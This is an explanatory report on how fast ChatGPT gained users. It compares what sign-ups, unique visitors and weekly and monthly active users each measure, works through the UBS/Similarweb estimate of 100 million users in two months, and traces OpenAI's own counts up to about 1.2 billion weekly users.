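# How fast ChatGPT spread and how its uptake changed public debate about AI

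## ChatGPT's launch and what counts as a user

ChatGPT is a chat service from OpenAI, a San Francisco company founded in 2015. It writes replies to questions and requests typed in ordinary language, using a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue or answer text. ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022, and less than four years later OpenAI counted more than a billion users a week. People with opposing views on AI cite that speed as proof that LLMs are useful, as a reason to regulate them quickly, or as a sign that schools and legislatures cannot keep up. However, the published figures do not all count the same thing, which causes some of the disagreement about how fast ChatGPT spread.

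### The launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" that was free during the preview period. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted to collect users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its developer services. *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, The Decoder's news report on the launch, mentions only one requirement for access, an OpenAI account. People used ChatGPT through a website and did not need to program. ChatGPT had no internet connection, so it declined questions about current topics.

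OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Human trainers first wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and it adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to produce replies with high scores.

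A pair of samples in the launch post illustrates the effect of the fine-tuning. The prompt asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote that Columbus had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and offered to imagine the visit anyway. The launch changed the model's behavior along with the price and the chat format, so free access and the chat window do not fully explain the rush of users that followed. The rush also did not come from a sudden advance in the underlying model, which was most of a year old.

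OpenAI openly warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, could change its reply if a question was slightly reworded, was wordy, and would sometimes follow harmful instructions.

OpenAI did not expect a mass audience. A programmer's blog post for ChatGPT's third anniversary (Willison, 2025) reproduces the launch-day messages of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, who called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release". It also quotes a *Forbes* article from February 2023, in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalled that "none of us were that enamored by it". According to *Forbes*, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on assistants for particular fields, and returned to it in November when those assistants failed to catch on inside the company. John Schulman, who worked on ChatGPT, told *MIT Technology Review* that he had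 expected it to gain a following, but nothing like the mainstream popularity it got.

Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, and Brockman announced a million users within five days. The only source for the bet is one unnamed employee, and people may exaggerate how much a success surprised them. Altman's messages also suggest that the success was unexpected, and they are better evidence because he wrote them before anyone knew the outcome.

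### The measures

Brockman's million was the number of people who had signed up. In a service's first week, sign-ups and weekly users are nearly the same, because everyone who has joined did so within the past seven days. After that the two numbers diverge, and anyone citing a user count needs to say which one they mean.

A *registered account* is a login that someone has created. The total keeps growing even if most people leave, because it includes abandoned accounts until someone deletes them. One person may also have several accounts. The number of *unique visitors* is an estimate of how many distinct browsers or people opened a website in a given period. It includes people who looked at the page and left, and it can include the same person twice if they used both a phone and a laptop.

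*Active users* are the accounts or devices that used a service at least once in a set period: a day for daily active users, seven days for weekly active users (WAU), and a month for monthly active users (MAU). For the same service and definition of use, a monthly count is at least as large as the count for any week within that month, and a weekly count is at least as large as the count for any day within that week. The counts also depend on what qualifies as use. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), OpenAI's analysis of its own records, counts users as active only if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. The analysis covers free and paid individual plans and excludes users under 18.

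Surveys count people instead of accounts. The loosest measure is whether a person has *ever used* a tool, which includes anyone who tried it once years ago. An *adoption rate* is the share of a defined population that uses a technology, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the population, the period and the technology. For example, "forty per cent of adults used ChatGPT last week" and "forty per cent of office workers have tried generative AI" (AI that produces text, images, audio or video on request) could describe countries with very different levels of use.

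All of these measure *breadth of use*, or how many people use a technology at all, which economists call the extensive margin. *Intensity of use*, the intensive margin, is how often and for how long those people use it. For instance, OpenAI reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. This is a measure of intensity, so it doesn't depend on how many users ChatGPT has. In the same analysis, a measure named "breadth" refers to the range of tasks that one user has tried.

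### Ten people over one month

The differences are easier to see in an invented example, in which a street has ten residents and the month begins on a Monday and lasts exactly four weeks.

Ada uses ChatGPT every day on her phone, and on weekdays she also uses it through a second account on a laptop at work. Bruno uses it every weekday. Chen uses it on Saturdays and Dina on Mondays. Emil, who is sixteen, signs up in the first week, uses it every day that week for a school essay and then stops. Fatima signs up in the second week, asks one question and does not return. Goran opens the website in the third week, reads the front page and closes it. Hana tried ChatGPT last year and has not used it since. Ivo has never used it, but he often uses a bundled assistant, meaning a chat assistant inside a product people already use, in his case a messaging app. Jun does not use any chat assistant.

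| Measure | Who is in it | People | Accounts or browsers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered accounts at month's end | Ada to Fatima, Hana | 7 | 8 accounts |
| Ever used ChatGPT | Ada to Fatima, Hana | 7 | – |
| Unique visitors in the month | Ada to Goran | 7 | 8 browsers |
| Monthly active users | Ada to Fatima | 6 | 7 accounts |
| Weekly active users, fourth week | Ada, Bruno, Chen, Dina | 4 | 5 accounts |
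| Daily active users, last Wednesday | Ada, Bruno | 2 | 3 accounts |
| Used any generative AI in the month | Ada to Fatima, Ivo | 7 | – |
| Ever used any generative AI | Ada to Fatima, Hana, Ivo | 8 | – |

Every row in the table is correct. A company that wanted a large number could announce eight registered users, and a sceptic could reply that only two people use ChatGPT on a given day. With ten residents, the counts of people give adoption rates from 20% to 80%. The number seven appears four times in the table, for three different groups of people. Counting only adults excludes Emil and lowers the share of residents who used ChatGPT during the month from 60% to 56%, or five of nine.

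The measures can also move in opposite directions. Five people were active in each of the first two weeks and four in each of the next two. Over the same month, registered accounts rose from six to eight because Emil and Fatima joined. A newspaper could correctly report that the number of users had grown by a third or fallen by a fifth, depending on which measure it used.

These counts don't show how unevenly people use ChatGPT. Ada and Bruno account for 48 of the six monthly users' 64 combined days of use, or three-quarters. If those two sent twice as many messages next month, ChatGPT would matter more to life on the street, but no count of users would change. A single message from Jun would raise monthly users by one and change very little else.

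Some published figures confuse weekly and monthly users. Willison gives ChatGPT 800 million monthly users in November 2025, but OpenAI's figure was for weekly users. The monthly count must have been at least as high, so the error can only understate ChatGPT's reach. Other figures don't specify a period. According to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its models reached more than a billion "active users", without saying whether the count was weekly or monthly. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that the company later dated ChatGPT's first billion *weekly* users to August. Both statements can be true if the July figure covered a longer period or included people who use OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT.

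Comparing companies is harder still because they report different measures. The News in Data compares ChatGPT's weekly users with monthly users of Google's Gemini and Meta AI, and with early Facebook and Instagram figures that sometimes counted registrations. The well-known estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months refers to monthly users.

### The S-shaped curve

A count at one moment gives the level of use. Claims about speed need a series of counts, and usually some idea of what ordinary growth looks like. Researchers who study diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population and into its routines, commonly describe it with an S-shaped curve. Few people take up a new thing at first. Then uptake steepens, as users show it to others, and it levels off when most of those who will ever want it have it. The simplest formula for such a curve is the logistic function:

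N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here N(t) is the number of users at time t, and e is a constant, about 2.718. K is the ceiling, the number of users at which growth stops. The rate, r, sets how steeply the curve climbs. The midpoint, m, is the time when users reach half the ceiling and growth is fastest. The formula follows from assuming that new users per month equal r × N × (1 − N/K). As the number of users grows, more people hear about the product from them, but the last factor shrinks towards zero as fewer people are left to join.

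Suppose a town has a ceiling of 800 users, a growth rate of 0.5 a month and a midpoint at month 12. The town has 2 users at the start, 38 after six months, 400 after twelve, 762 after eighteen and 798 after two years. Growth peaks at 100 new users a month, in month 12.

A second town has the same growth rate but twice the ceiling, 1,600 users, and its midpoint comes at month 13.4. It also starts with 2 users and has 39 after six months. An observer at that point could not tell the two towns apart, although one will end up with twice as many users. Early figures can give a fairly good estimate of the growth rate but contain almost no information about the ceiling, so a fast start is weak evidence of how far a technology will spread.

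A logistic curve never turns down, so it suits a count of people who have ever used something. The number of weekly users can fall, as it did on the street of ten, and its ceiling may be well below that of the "ever used" count.

ChatGPT is sometimes presented as an exception to the S-curve, in which adoption starts slowly. *The 10% Who Move the World*, a newsletter essay from The Algorithmic Bridge, says ChatGPT seemingly broke this rule because people who had never mentioned AI were already sharing screenshots on launch day, and the stage at which only enthusiasts knew about it lasted a few hours. This may well be an accurate description of Twitter that day, but it is less clear whether the slow phase was missing. A million users is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's later weekly total, so the first week is on the flat early part of a curve drawn to that scale. The shape of the curve also depends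 on the chosen starting date. OpenAI had released earlier models, including GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex, and a curve for LLM use in general would begin with their users, well before November 2022.

The most recent figure comes from an OpenAI press briefing on 2 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports about 1.2 billion weekly active users. *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief from DoNews that credits Bloomberg, reports slightly more. The figure is OpenAI's own count of its users over seven days. We still need to explain how ChatGPT reached it from a million sign-ups and how far anyone outside OpenAI can confirm it.

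## The estimate of 100 million users in two months

The best-known figure about ChatGPT's growth is that it had 100 million monthly users two months after launch. The figure comes from a research note that the Swiss bank UBS issued on 1 February 2023, not from OpenAI. UBS used website traffic estimates from Similarweb, a company that sells such data.

### How the claim arose

The earlier claim of a million users in five days came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who tweeted on 5 December 2022, "ChatGPT launched on wednesday. today it crossed 1 million users!" (reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *ChatGPT launched on Wednesday already crosses 1 million users!*). Altman wrote "users", but the million were sign-ups. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) traced the claim to this tweet and saw no strong reason to doubt it, but noted that it was imprecise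 and came from someone with a product to promote.

A service that people already know can easily gain a million sign-ups. By Korzekwa's figures, Instagram's Android version passed a million users on its first day in 2012, when Instagram was already 18 months old. Altman said ChatGPT later gained a million sign-ups in a single hour, after OpenAI released a popular image generator (Morris, 2025, *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*).

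Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT's website had about 13 million unique visitors on an average day in January 2023, more than twice the December level. UBS then estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January. Reuters reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) that this made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

The UBS analysts quoted by Reuters were more cautious, writing that "we cannot recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app". Korzekwa considers that remark reasonable but the claim of an outright record a misreport. Press coverage soon dropped the caution, and Fortune (2025) stated both the 100 million figure and the record as fact.

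### How a web-traffic panel produces a number

Similarweb has no access to OpenAI's records. It says it uses four sources of data: consumer products that record browsing on the devices they run on, websites that share their own visitor statistics, partners such as internet providers, and public information collected from the web. It combines them in statistical models that also use population figures for each country.

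The recorded devices form a panel, and analysts scale up from it to estimate total traffic. Suppose a country has 50 million devices and the panel includes 100,000 of them. If 300 panel devices open ChatGPT's website on a Tuesday, that is 0.3% of the panel, and the estimate for the country is 150,000 visitors. The real models are more elaborate, but they still use a small part of a large population to estimate the behavior of the whole.

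Several things can go wrong:

- **Several devices.** According to Similarweb's *Unique Visitors*, each device has one ID, and the total adds desktop and mobile visitors without removing duplicates, so one person can count twice. A family that shares one computer counts once.
- **Workplace networks.** Many employers do not let staff install the software that feeds a panel, so use at work can be missing. Data from internet providers may not distinguish the people in one office.
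- **Countries with few panel members.** If a panel has 500 devices in a country of 20 million, each stands for 40,000. Ten visitors in the panel become 400,000 in the estimate, and five more or fewer, which could easily happen by chance, would make it 600,000 or 200,000.
- **Unusual members.** People who install browser add-ons may also be quicker to try a new chatbot, which would make the estimate too high.

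Some visitors also never got to use ChatGPT. Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, Similarweb's own post on the UBS note, mentions notices telling people that ChatGPT was overloaded and unavailable. But ChatGPT had no mobile app of its own in January 2023, so the website figures for that month, unlike later ones, did not miss a separate group of app users.

*Measuring user interactions with websites* (Jansen, Jung and Salminen, 2022) compared a year of Similarweb's monthly averages for 86 websites in 26 countries with those from Google Analytics, which counts visitors through code on the site itself. Similarweb's figures were 19.4% lower for visits and 38.7% lower for unique visitors, although the two services ranked the sites in a similar order. If the same gap applied to ChatGPT, Google Analytics would have shown about 163 million visitors where Similarweb showed 100 million. Those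 visitors would not all be different people, because Google Analytics relies on cookies, and one person can have several.

The average also combines large overestimates and underestimates. Jansen and colleagues cite a Czech study in which Similarweb's figures were within 30% of another measurement service's for only about half of 487 websites. ChatGPT's site was two months old and growing very fast, so it was probably harder to estimate than most.

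### From 13 million a day to 100 million a month

The news reports on the UBS note did not explain how the analysts got from daily visitors to monthly users. The two are related by a simple formula:

monthly users = average daily users / share of monthly users who come on an average day

With 13 million a day and 100 million a month, the share is 13%. That is the same as saying that the average user came on four of January's 31 days. If the share is wrong, the monthly total changes a great deal, even if the daily figure is exactly right:

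| Share who come on an average day | Days of use in January | Monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 65 million |
| 13% | 4.0 | 100 million |
| 10.5% | 3.3 | 124 million |
| 10% | 3.1 | 130 million |

The 10.5% is UBS's own figure for December. *Fastest-growing consumer app in history*, Bhaimiya's article for *Business Insider*, which had seen the note, gives about six million daily visitors and 57 million monthly users for that month. A low share is plausible for a service growing this fast, because someone who discovered ChatGPT on 25 January had only a week to return that month. Duplicate devices also lower the share, because a person who uses a phone on some days and a laptop on others is one visitor on any given day but two in the monthly total.

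UBS's "monthly active users" were very likely Similarweb's monthly unique visitors, since the two counts give similar numbers of visits per person. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* (2023) gives 266 million visits in December, 616 million in January and just over a billion in February, when the site had 153 million unique visitors. Dividing visits by UBS's monthly users gives 4.7 visits per user in December and 6.2 in January. Dividing February's visits by Similarweb's unique visitors gives 6.5. A 2023 press article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American non-profit, also objected that the estimate rested on website visits, while the figures for TikTok and Instagram were official counts of active users.

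Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, quotes a *New York Times* story in which two people with knowledge of the figures said that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day two months after its debut. Willison trusts these figures more than the estimate of 100 million. Similarweb's total for January works out to about 20 million visits a day, roughly four times as many. The insiders' figures may have been some weeks old, but even Similarweb's December average was 8.6 million a day. The insiders may also have counted only people who logged in. Without knowing what they counted or when, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from error in the panel. ChatGPT almost certainly had tens of millions of monthly users by the end of January and may have had 100 million, but the public evidence does not establish the higher figure.

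### The comparison with TikTok and Instagram

Reuters compared ChatGPT's two months with the about nine months TikTok took after its global launch and the two and a half years Instagram took. Hu credits these times to Sensor Tower, a firm that analyzes mobile apps. Bhaimiya credits Similarweb and adds four and a half years for Spotify.

ChatGPT would still have reached 100 million users faster than TikTok if the January estimate was somewhat too high. Similarweb's estimate of visits rose by 62.5% in February. If only 65 million people used ChatGPT in January and users grew at the same rate as visits, it passed 100 million about a month later than UBS thought, still far sooner than TikTok's nine months. The lead is less certain if the true January figure was closer to 30 million.

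The claim of an all-time record is weaker. Korzekwa found that Pokémon GO, a mobile game released in July 2016, reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million monthly users. Downloads are a looser measure, because some people install an app and never open it. Pokémon GO also had months of advance publicity, while Korzekwa found no news articles that mentioned ChatGPT before its launch.

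### OpenAI's count in November 2023

OpenAI first gave a figure for active users on 6 November 2023, when Altman told its developer conference that ChatGPT had 100 million a week (Brady, 2023, *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps*). The number of monthly users must have been at least as high, so ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within about eleven months of launch. This is enough to show that it got there faster than Instagram, but not that it got there faster than TikTok.

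The November announcement of 100 million weekly users cannot confirm the UBS estimate of 100 million monthly users in January. ChatGPT could have reached the November figure by growing slowly from 100 million monthly users in January, or by growing quickly from 40 million. The announcement does make it unlikely that tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT out of curiosity in its first winter and then abandoned it.

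### The fall in traffic in mid-2023

That story had seemed plausible in the summer. Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by 9.7% in June 2023, the first monthly fall since the launch, and titled its post on the figures *ChatGPT Drops About 10% in Traffic as the Novelty Wears Off*. Unique visitors fell by only 5.7%, so part of the decline came from people visiting less often. Visits fell by another 9.6% in July, to about 18% below their May level.

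Similarweb's *ChatGPT Traffic Declines for Second Month. Will Back-To-School Make It Surge Again?* (2023) considered school holidays as another explanation for the decline. Similarweb estimated that 27% of ChatGPT's adult audience was between 18 and 24. If that group also made 27% of the visits, it would have had to cut its use by about two-thirds to cause the whole decline. School pupils under 18, whom Similarweb's age estimates leave out, could account for some of the rest.

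Some of the use may have moved elsewhere. OpenAI had released a mobile app in May, but Fortune (2023), which suggested that people might be tiring of chatbots, reported only web traffic. Microsoft also offered OpenAI's newest model for free in its Bing search engine. Web visits to Character.AI, a rival chatbot site, fell 32% in June, but Similarweb later found that growth in Character.AI's app had more than made up for the loss.

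Similarweb first estimated the June fall in the United States at 10.3%, then a month later at 15%. By May 2024, it reported record traffic, with more than 100 million visits on each of two days, compared with 28 million on the busiest day of January 2023. The recovery shows that the fall was temporary, but not how much of the fall came from holidays, the new app or fading curiosity.

### Threads and the speed record

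ChatGPT's supposed record lasted about five months. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched Threads, an app for short public posts, on 5 July 2023. Five days later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced 100 million sign-ups. Reuters reported that Threads had taken the record from ChatGPT, in a story the Inquirer published as *Meta’s Twitter rival Threads surges to 100 million users faster than ChatGPT*.

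Threads could recruit from Instagram's existing users, while ChatGPT had no such audience. Meta's *Introducing Threads* (2023) explains that people logged in with their Instagram account, kept their username and could choose to follow the same accounts as before. Instagram had two billion users, according to CBS News' *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg says Threads has passed 100 million signups*, so Threads needed only one in twenty of them to sign up. New ChatGPT users had to find the website and create an OpenAI account. The sign-ups for Threads therefore measure how well Instagram could send its users to a new product, as well as how many people wanted that product.

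Similarweb estimated that Threads' daily users fell from 49 million to 23.6 million in a week (Morris, 2023, *Threads has reportedly lost half of its active users*). Zuckerberg told employees at the end of July that more than half of the people who signed up had not stayed (Morris, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg is exploring ‘retention-driving hooks’ to keep Threads users engaged*). In October he said Threads had "just under 100 million monthly actives" (quoted in Social Media Today).

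Threads was probably no slower than ChatGPT on a monthly count. Everyone who signed up in July used Threads at least once that month, so it probably had more than 100 million monthly users in July and fewer in October. A monthly count in a service's first weeks includes everyone who tried it once out of curiosity, as does the UBS estimate for ChatGPT. Unlike Threads, ChatGPT kept growing, and Similarweb's count of its monthly visitors rose by about half between January and February 2023.

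## How OpenAI counts its users, and the growth to 1.2 billion a week

Since November 2023, most figures for ChatGPT's size have come from OpenAI. The company counts activity on its own servers, whereas Similarweb estimates it from a sample of devices. But OpenAI's servers record accounts and browsers, not people, and nobody outside the company can inspect the records.

### Accounts, cookies and plans

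The most detailed public description of how OpenAI counts its users is in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization. Six of the seven authors worked at OpenAI. The method is in a footnote. Critics rediscovered the footnote in December 2026, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes it. OpenAI counts distinct login credentials for people who log in and cookies for people who don't. Cookies are small files that a website stores in a browser to recognize it later.

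Both methods can count one person twice if they have a second account, use a second device without logging in, or delete their cookies. The paper acknowledges that the count can exceed the number of distinct people.

They do not say how much duplicates inflate the count. The number of people equals the count divided by one plus the average number of extra accounts or browsers per person. If one person in ten is counted twice, 1.2 billion counted users are about 1.09 billion people. The number of people would fall below a billion only if there were more than one extra account or browser for every five people. Families who share an account have the opposite effect, because several people are counted as one user.

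Counting logged-out visitors also affects the growth rate. ChatGPT required an account at launch, so the earliest figures cannot include them, while the 2025 paper does. Radar Digital notes that it is unclear when OpenAI began including them in its public figures. If the company added them between two announcements, that change alone would have raised the count.

OpenAI's published analyses count only users who sent a message in the past seven days. Its announcements usually give only a total, so readers have to assume the same rule applies.

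The announcements cover more plans than the research. In August 2025, OpenAI said its figure of 700 million included the free version, the Plus and Pro plans for individuals, and the Enterprise, Team and Edu plans for organizations, according to Samaa TV. Chatterji and colleagues studied only the free, Plus and Pro plans. Leaving out the organizational plans made little difference to the total at the time, since OpenAI had five million paying business users, less than 1% of 700 million.

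Chatterji and colleagues say those 700 million users are about 10% of the world's adults. That share is probably a little too high, because they count every account or browser as a separate adult.

### From 100 million to 1.2 billion

Altman announced the first figure in the series, 100 million weekly users, in November 2023. OpenAI confirmed more than 200 million in late August 2024, in a report that Willison (2024) quotes. For 2025, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives about 400 million in February and 800 million in October, and Samaa TV gives 500 million in March and 700 million in August. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported about 900 million on 27 February 2026. OpenAI announced more than a billion active users on 31 July 2026, although it later dated the first billion weekly users to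 August, according to The News in Data.

OpenAI gave the figure of 1.2 billion weekly users earlier than some reports suggest, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), a 29 September post about its developer conference. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, repeated it on 2 November, according to Sacra, and OpenAI gave it again at its press briefing in December.

The table shows how fast the count grew between announcements. The doubling time is how long the count would take to double if it kept growing at the same percentage rate:

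doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 / ln(new count / old count)

| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Months since previous figure | Gain per month (millions) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | – | – | – |
| August 2024 | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| February 2025 | 400 | 6 | 33 | 6 |
| March 2025 | 500 | 1 | 100 | 3 |
| August 2025 | 700 | 4 | 50 | 8 |
| October 2025 | 800 | 2 | 50 | 10 |
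| February 2026 | 900 | 5 | 20 | 29 |
| July 2026 | 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| September 2026 | 1,200 | 2 | 100 | 8 |

The count grew twelvefold over the whole period of about 35 months, doubling every ten months or slightly less on average, but the pace was very uneven. The count doubled between February and October 2025, then took another ten months to grow by a quarter. After that, OpenAI reported 200 million more users within about 60 days.

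The figures are all rounded, so the monthly gains are approximate, especially over short intervals. But rounding cannot explain the jump in late summer 2026. ChatGPT had just under a billion weekly users on 28 July, according to internal figures reported by The Information, a technology news site. Even if "1.2 billion" was rounded up from 1.15 billion, ChatGPT gained at least 150 million weekly users in two months, a monthly pace almost four times that of the previous ten months.

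The public evidence does not show what caused the jump. OpenAI had released new models in early July and cut the price of the cheapest one at the end of the month, although CTV News describes that cut as a response to costs for businesses and developers. Students returning from summer holidays may have contributed, as they probably did after web traffic fell in 2023. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presented at the conference on 29 September, came too late to have had an effect. OpenAI may also have changed its counting method, but no source reports that it did.

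The burst of growth apparently did not last. At 100 million new users a month, ChatGPT would have had about 1.4 billion weekly users by early December, but OpenAI was still giving a figure of about 1.2 billion then.

OpenAI's growth rates can be used to estimate ChatGPT's audience before the company published weekly figures. According to Samaa TV, OpenAI said that the 700 million weekly users of August 2025 were more than four times the number a year earlier, and that growth in the year before that had been 2.5-fold. These rates imply at most 175 million weekly users in early August 2024 and roughly 70 million in August 2023. Both estimates fit OpenAI's later announcements, and they suggest that ChatGPT kept a large weekly audience through the summer when its web traffic fell.

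### The missed target

The Information reported that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. It got there about seven months late. The target would have seemed plausible earlier that year. ChatGPT needed to gain about 60 million users a month to go from 400 million in February to a billion in December, and it gained about 50 million a month until October. But by October it still needed another 200 million in less than three months.

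Instead, growth slowed. The Keyword calculated that the count rose by 13% in the nearly five months to late February 2026. Muppidi had already reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that ChatGPT was approaching 900 million soon after Google released a new version of Gemini in November. CTV News and The Next Web mention competition as a reason for the delay. That is plausible, but the timing alone cannot show how many people chose a rival over ChatGPT, since many use more than one chatbot.

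A forecaster who fitted an S-shaped curve to the figures in July 2026 could reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT was nearing a ceiling of about a billion users. Growth had slowed, but that was weak evidence of where it would end, and the forecast would have been wrong two months later.

### "Reach", "collective" and "people"

OpenAI uses similar-sounding descriptions for different counts of its users. The billion active users of July 2026 were those that "our models now reach". CTV News explains that this covered all of OpenAI's interfaces, including Codex, its programming assistant, and ChatGPT Work, which can use other applications on the user's behalf. February's figure of 900 million was for ChatGPT alone.

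The conference post of 29 September refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". "Collective" could mean a total across products, or all the people outside developers can reach through ChatGPT. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the conference, gives more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT and a separate figure of more than 35 million for ChatGPT Work and Codex. Those 35 million are about 3% of 1.2 billion, so including them would change the total little. Adding them also could not explain the increase of 200 million since July, especially since the July figure already covered both products.

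OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), the Japanese version of the same post, gives a total of 1.2 billion users but omits "weekly". A reader could take this as the number of people who have ever signed up, which would be a much weaker claim.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published on 6 August, describes ChatGPT's users as "more than 1 billion people". The company had only just passed a billion by a count that includes duplicates, so the number of distinct people was very likely still below a billion. The Next Web also mistakenly equates a billion weekly users with roughly one in eight people online, when a billion is about an eighth of everyone on Earth, online or not.

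### Paying subscribers

The number of people who pay for ChatGPT appeared to double in 2026, partly because OpenAI changed what it counted. In February, it reported more than 50 million consumer subscribers. In December, it reported 100 million paid plans, a figure that combines consumer and business plans, as Kowalski (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*.

A fairer comparison includes the business users OpenAI already had in February. It then had more than nine million paying business users, according to DoNews, which brings the total with paying consumers to about 59 million. From that total, paid use grew by about 70% in nine months, still much faster than weekly users, who increased by a third. Paying users rose from about 6.6% of weekly users to about 8.3%.

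Consumer subscriptions had grown more slowly before that. Mr Branding (2026), a blog that draws on reporting by The Information and Reuters, puts them at roughly 35 million in July 2025. The same post describes the nine million business users as nine million paying businesses, which cannot be right because OpenAI claimed only about two million businesses in July 2026 and 2.5 million in September.

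Paid plans are better evidence than weekly user counts that people value ChatGPT, since few people pay for a service they tried once out of curiosity. But someone with both a personal and a work plan can be counted twice, and an employer may pay for staff who rarely use it. Counting paid plans also leaves out the more than nine in ten weekly users who do not pay.

### Messages per user

Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That is about 26 messages per user per week, or fewer than four a day. The typical user probably sends fewer, because a small group of heavy users can produce much of the total.

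Samaa TV quotes an OpenAI figure from the same summer of more than three billion messages a day. That is at least 21 billion a week, or 17% more than in the paper. OpenAI's total included business plans and the paper's did not, but the five million paying business users would each have had to send more than 80 messages a day to account for the whole difference. The two totals must also differ in date or in what counts as a message.

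The researchers used an LLM to sort messages by topic and purpose so that no person had to read them. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the data as 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a more specific count of 1.58 million messages from 1.1 million conversations. It also says the messages came from logged-in adults, so the findings on topics exclude people who used ChatGPT without an account.

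Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later, though the number of work messages also grew. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. Because most messages are unrelated to work, studies of ChatGPT's effects in offices leave out most of what people do with it.

### Whether people use it more over time

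OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, which suggests that ChatGPT becomes a habit. The company followed a random 0.1% of accounts created between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, and compared each user's messages over the latest 28 days with those in the first 28 days. The records ended on 31 May 2026, so only accounts created in the first six or seven weeks of the sign-up period were old enough to have six months of data.

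OpenAI excluded people who sent no messages in their first 28 days. It does not say in its note on the method how it treated people who later quit, which could change the result. Suppose ten new users each send 20 messages in their first month. Six months later, four have quit and the other six each send 30 messages a month. Use has risen by 50% among those who stayed, but the average for the original ten has fallen from 20 to 18.

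The same analysis found that users doubled the number of task categories they had tried, out of 53. That measure is cumulative, so it cannot fall. A person who tried image generation once in January is still counted as having tried it in June.

OpenAI attributes the growing activity of older accounts to better models and to people discovering new uses. The two causes are hard to separate because a person who signed up in October was using a better product by May.

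### Region, language, age and names

ChatGPT's users have become more like the general population since its launch. When it came out, about 80% of its users had typically masculine first names, according to Quartz. The share with typically feminine names was 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. OpenAI does not ask users for their gender, so it infers gender from names and leaves out names that fit neither group. It also leaves out countries where it cannot classify the names of at least half the active users. The change is large enough to be real, but the exact shares depend on which names the method can classify.

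The figures on age measure shares of messages rather than shares of users. Quartz reports that, among users in the 2025 study who had given their age, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages. By mid-2026, people over 35 were sending a larger share than a year earlier in almost every country, and their share in France and Czechia had risen by more than ten percentage points. More older people may have joined, or existing older users may have begun to write more. None of these data cover under-18s, although teenagers are central to the debate about chatbots in schools.

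Use has grown fastest in poorer countries. By May 2025, it was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. OpenAI later found the fastest relative growth since July 2023 in Africa and Asia. However, relative growth favors places that started with few users. A country that goes from one million users to ten million has grown tenfold but added fewer people than one that goes from 50 million to 70 million. India also has many users in absolute terms. It passed 100 million weekly users in February 2026, as SMEStreet's *OpenAI Signals Report Highlights AI Use Trends In India* reported. That was about one in nine of ChatGPT's users at the time.

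More than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic are the most common of these, while the shares of Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown by the largest percentage since July 2023.

### What outsiders can check

Since February 2026, OpenAI has published regular data on use under the name OpenAI Signals. Anyone can download the files, but they do not contain enough information to reproduce the headline count. They show regional growth relative to July 2023, but not how many users each region had then. They also rank countries by messages sent per person. A country can move up ten places because its use rose sharply or because the countries above it had only slightly higher use, and the ranking does not show which.

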